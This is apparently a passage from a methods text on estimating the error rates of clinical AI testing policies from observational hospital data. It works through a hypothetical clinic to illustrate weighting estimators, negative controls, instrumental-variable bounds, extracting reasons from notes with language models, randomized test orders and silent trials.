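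Patients with a recorded high result and a scan get a weight of $1/(0.8 \times 0.8) = 1.56$, and those with a recorded low result and a scan get $1/(0.8 \times 0.2) = 6.25$. The 96 wrong diagnoses in the first group count as 150 and the 8 in the second count as 50, so the estimate is 20%. Under the model, a result can affect later orders whether or not it was recorded, but it cannot affect its own chance of being recorded. The model would therefore fail if the connection lost mostly high results. Like other missing-data methods, it also requires NDE.

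For features that don't change during testing, the hybrid estimator that von Kleist and colleagues tried in simulations doesn't need every test. Let $X_{\text{adj}}$ be the facts that influenced the orders, $R_{\text{adj}}$ an indicator that all of them were recorded, $R$ the set of recorded tests, and $R'$ the set that the candidate policy orders. For a policy that always makes the same choices, the weight is

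$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{R_{\text{adj}} = 1\}}{P(R_{\text{adj}} = 1 \mid X_{\text{adj}})} \times \frac{\mathbf{1}\{R \ge R'\}}{P(R \ge R' \mid X_{\text{adj}},\, R_{\text{adj}} = 1)}.$$

Suppose the clinic's nurses had recorded whether the patient looked ill, yes or no, for a random half of patients. The first fraction would be 2 for those patients and zero for the rest. The second would be $1/0.7$ for tested low-risk patients who looked ill and $1/0.1$ for the other tested low-risk patients. Among patients with this record, the two groups would have on average 7 and 0.5 wrong diagnoses, which count as $7 \times 2/0.7 = 20$ and $0.5 \times 2/0.1 = 10$. The total is 30, the true number for the low-risk group.

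Each fraction has its own overlap condition. For every value of the hidden fact, staff must sometimes have recorded it, and clinicians must sometimes have ordered at least the tests the policy would order. If nurses note when a patient looks ill but never when she looks well, the first condition fails. A recorded yes or no for half of patients is therefore more useful than occasional remarks in everyone's notes.

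Both methods discard many records. In the earlier example of ten tests, each ordered for half of patients, the semi-offline estimator could use one record in four to evaluate a policy that orders two tests. If the clinicians' orders also depended on three other results, the hybrid estimator would need all five results and could use one record in 32. The block-conditional approach would need all ten, which leaves about one record in 1,000.

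### Tests for hidden confounding

A negative control outcome is one that the decision can't have caused but that unrecorded facts about the patient might influence. For example, a troponin test can't cause a hip fracture six months later. If tested patients still have more hip fractures than untested patients with the same recorded history, the tested patients were probably frailer than their records showed.

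For diseases already present on arrival, the diagnosis can serve as a negative control. The clinic's gap in disease rates between tested and untested low-risk patients (25% versus 6%) would be a warning. Such a gap can also come from a badly fitted ordering model, so the analyst should first check whether a more flexible model removes it.

Negative controls reveal confounding but do not remove it on their own. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) notes that they can help narrow sensitivity bounds by providing information about the hidden cause. Other methods use measured proxies for a hidden cause. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty.

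An instrument is something that changes who gets tested but is otherwise unrelated to patients' outcomes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study used triage shifts this way, and staffing levels could work similarly if the clinic's low-risk patients arrive on busy and quiet shifts by chance.

| Low-risk patients | Busy shifts | Quiet shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 300 | 300 |
| Tested | 35 | 85 |
| Wrong diagnoses among those tested | 6 | 9 |

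The error rate among tested patients is 17% on busy shifts and 11% on quiet ones, because busy doctors save the test for patients who look worst. If doctors had no hidden reasons for testing, the two rates would be about the same, so comparing them can reveal confounding even when nobody recorded the reason. With so few patients, however, the gap could easily be chance, and the clinic would need nearly ten times as many records to detect it reliably.

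An instrument can also provide bounds without a sensitivity parameter. On each kind of shift, the error rate from testing everyone must be at least the share of all patients who were tested and wrongly diagnosed. It can be at most that share plus the share who were not tested. The analyst takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound:

$$\max_z P(A=1,\, C=1 \mid z) \;\le\; P(C(1)=1) \;\le\; \min_z \big[P(A=1,\, C=1 \mid z) + P(A=0 \mid z)\big].$$

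Here $z$ is the kind of shift, and $C = 1$ means a wrong diagnosis. For low-risk patients, the bounds are 3% and 75%, and the true rate is 5%. The bounds would be much closer together if nearly everyone were tested on one kind of shift. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines an instrument with a sensitivity parameter.

Staffing may be a poor instrument if a flu outbreak fills the clinic with sicker patients, or if rushed staff perform the test badly. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) applies a version of the marginal sensitivity model to the instrument. The analyst can then see how the conclusions change if patients on busy and quiet shifts differ slightly.

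### Getting the reasons into the record

Language models could read the notes written before each decision and turn them into variables for the ordering model. A variable for whether the patient looks ill, for example, should have three values: looks ill, doesn't look ill, and not mentioned. Treating silence as "doesn't look ill" would cause bias when doctors mention that a patient looks ill only to justify an order. Reviewers should also check the language model's answers separately for tested and untested patients, because tested patients may have longer notes, which would give it more chances to find the sign.

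If the estimate changes after the analyst adds these variables, the earlier estimate was probably confounded. Even if it doesn't change, doctors may have had reasons they never wrote down, so extraction can reduce confounding but cannot show how much remains.

A hospital could instead ask clinicians for their reasons as they work. An order form with a required "reason for test" box would miss the patients who didn't get the test, so the question has to come before the decision and cover everyone. At the clinic, asking "Does this patient look ill?" at triage would bring the estimate back to 11%. Asking it for a random half of patients and using the hybrid estimator would also work, and would take less staff time. In a real hospital, nobody knows in advance whether one question covers all the hidden reasons. A general rating of how worried the clinician is might capture more of them, though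 it would probably still miss some.

### Randomized orders and silent running

Randomizing a few orders can both reveal confounding and remove it. Suppose that whenever a doctor at the clinic decides not to test a low-risk patient, a computer orders the test anyway with 5% probability. About 24 of the 480 untested low-risk patients would then be tested, and each would represent 20 of the 480. Under NUC, we would expect 3 of the 24 (12.5%) to be diagnosed wrongly. At the true rate of 3.1%, the average would be less than one.

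With only 24 patients, the clinic couldn't reliably tell these rates apart. If it saw 10,000 patients instead of 1,000, about 240 would receive a randomized test. The clinic would expect 30 wrong diagnoses among them under NUC, but only 7 or 8 under the true rate. It could then replace the assumption about untested low-risk patients with a direct estimate. Sampling error in this part of the estimate would add about half a percentage point to the standard error of the overall error rate.

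The experiment covers only the decisions it randomizes. Untested high-risk patients would need their own randomization, as would each later decision in a sequence. An extra blood test for a low-risk patient is also much easier to justify than a randomly ordered angiogram. Patients can refuse the extra test, and if those who refuse differ from those who accept, some confounding returns.

In a silent trial, the AI runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its recommendations. The trial shows what information the AI would have at each moment, without the hindsight in discharge summaries, and how often it would order a test that the clinician skips. But the results of those skipped tests are still missing, and a multi-step policy may be unable to continue past the first missing result. A silent trial alone therefore doesn't reveal or reduce confounding.

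However, it can show where to collect more data. If the AI and the clinicians disagree about 50 patients a week, the hospital could limit its randomized tests to those patients. It could also ask the clinicians, while they still remember the patient, why they skipped the test.
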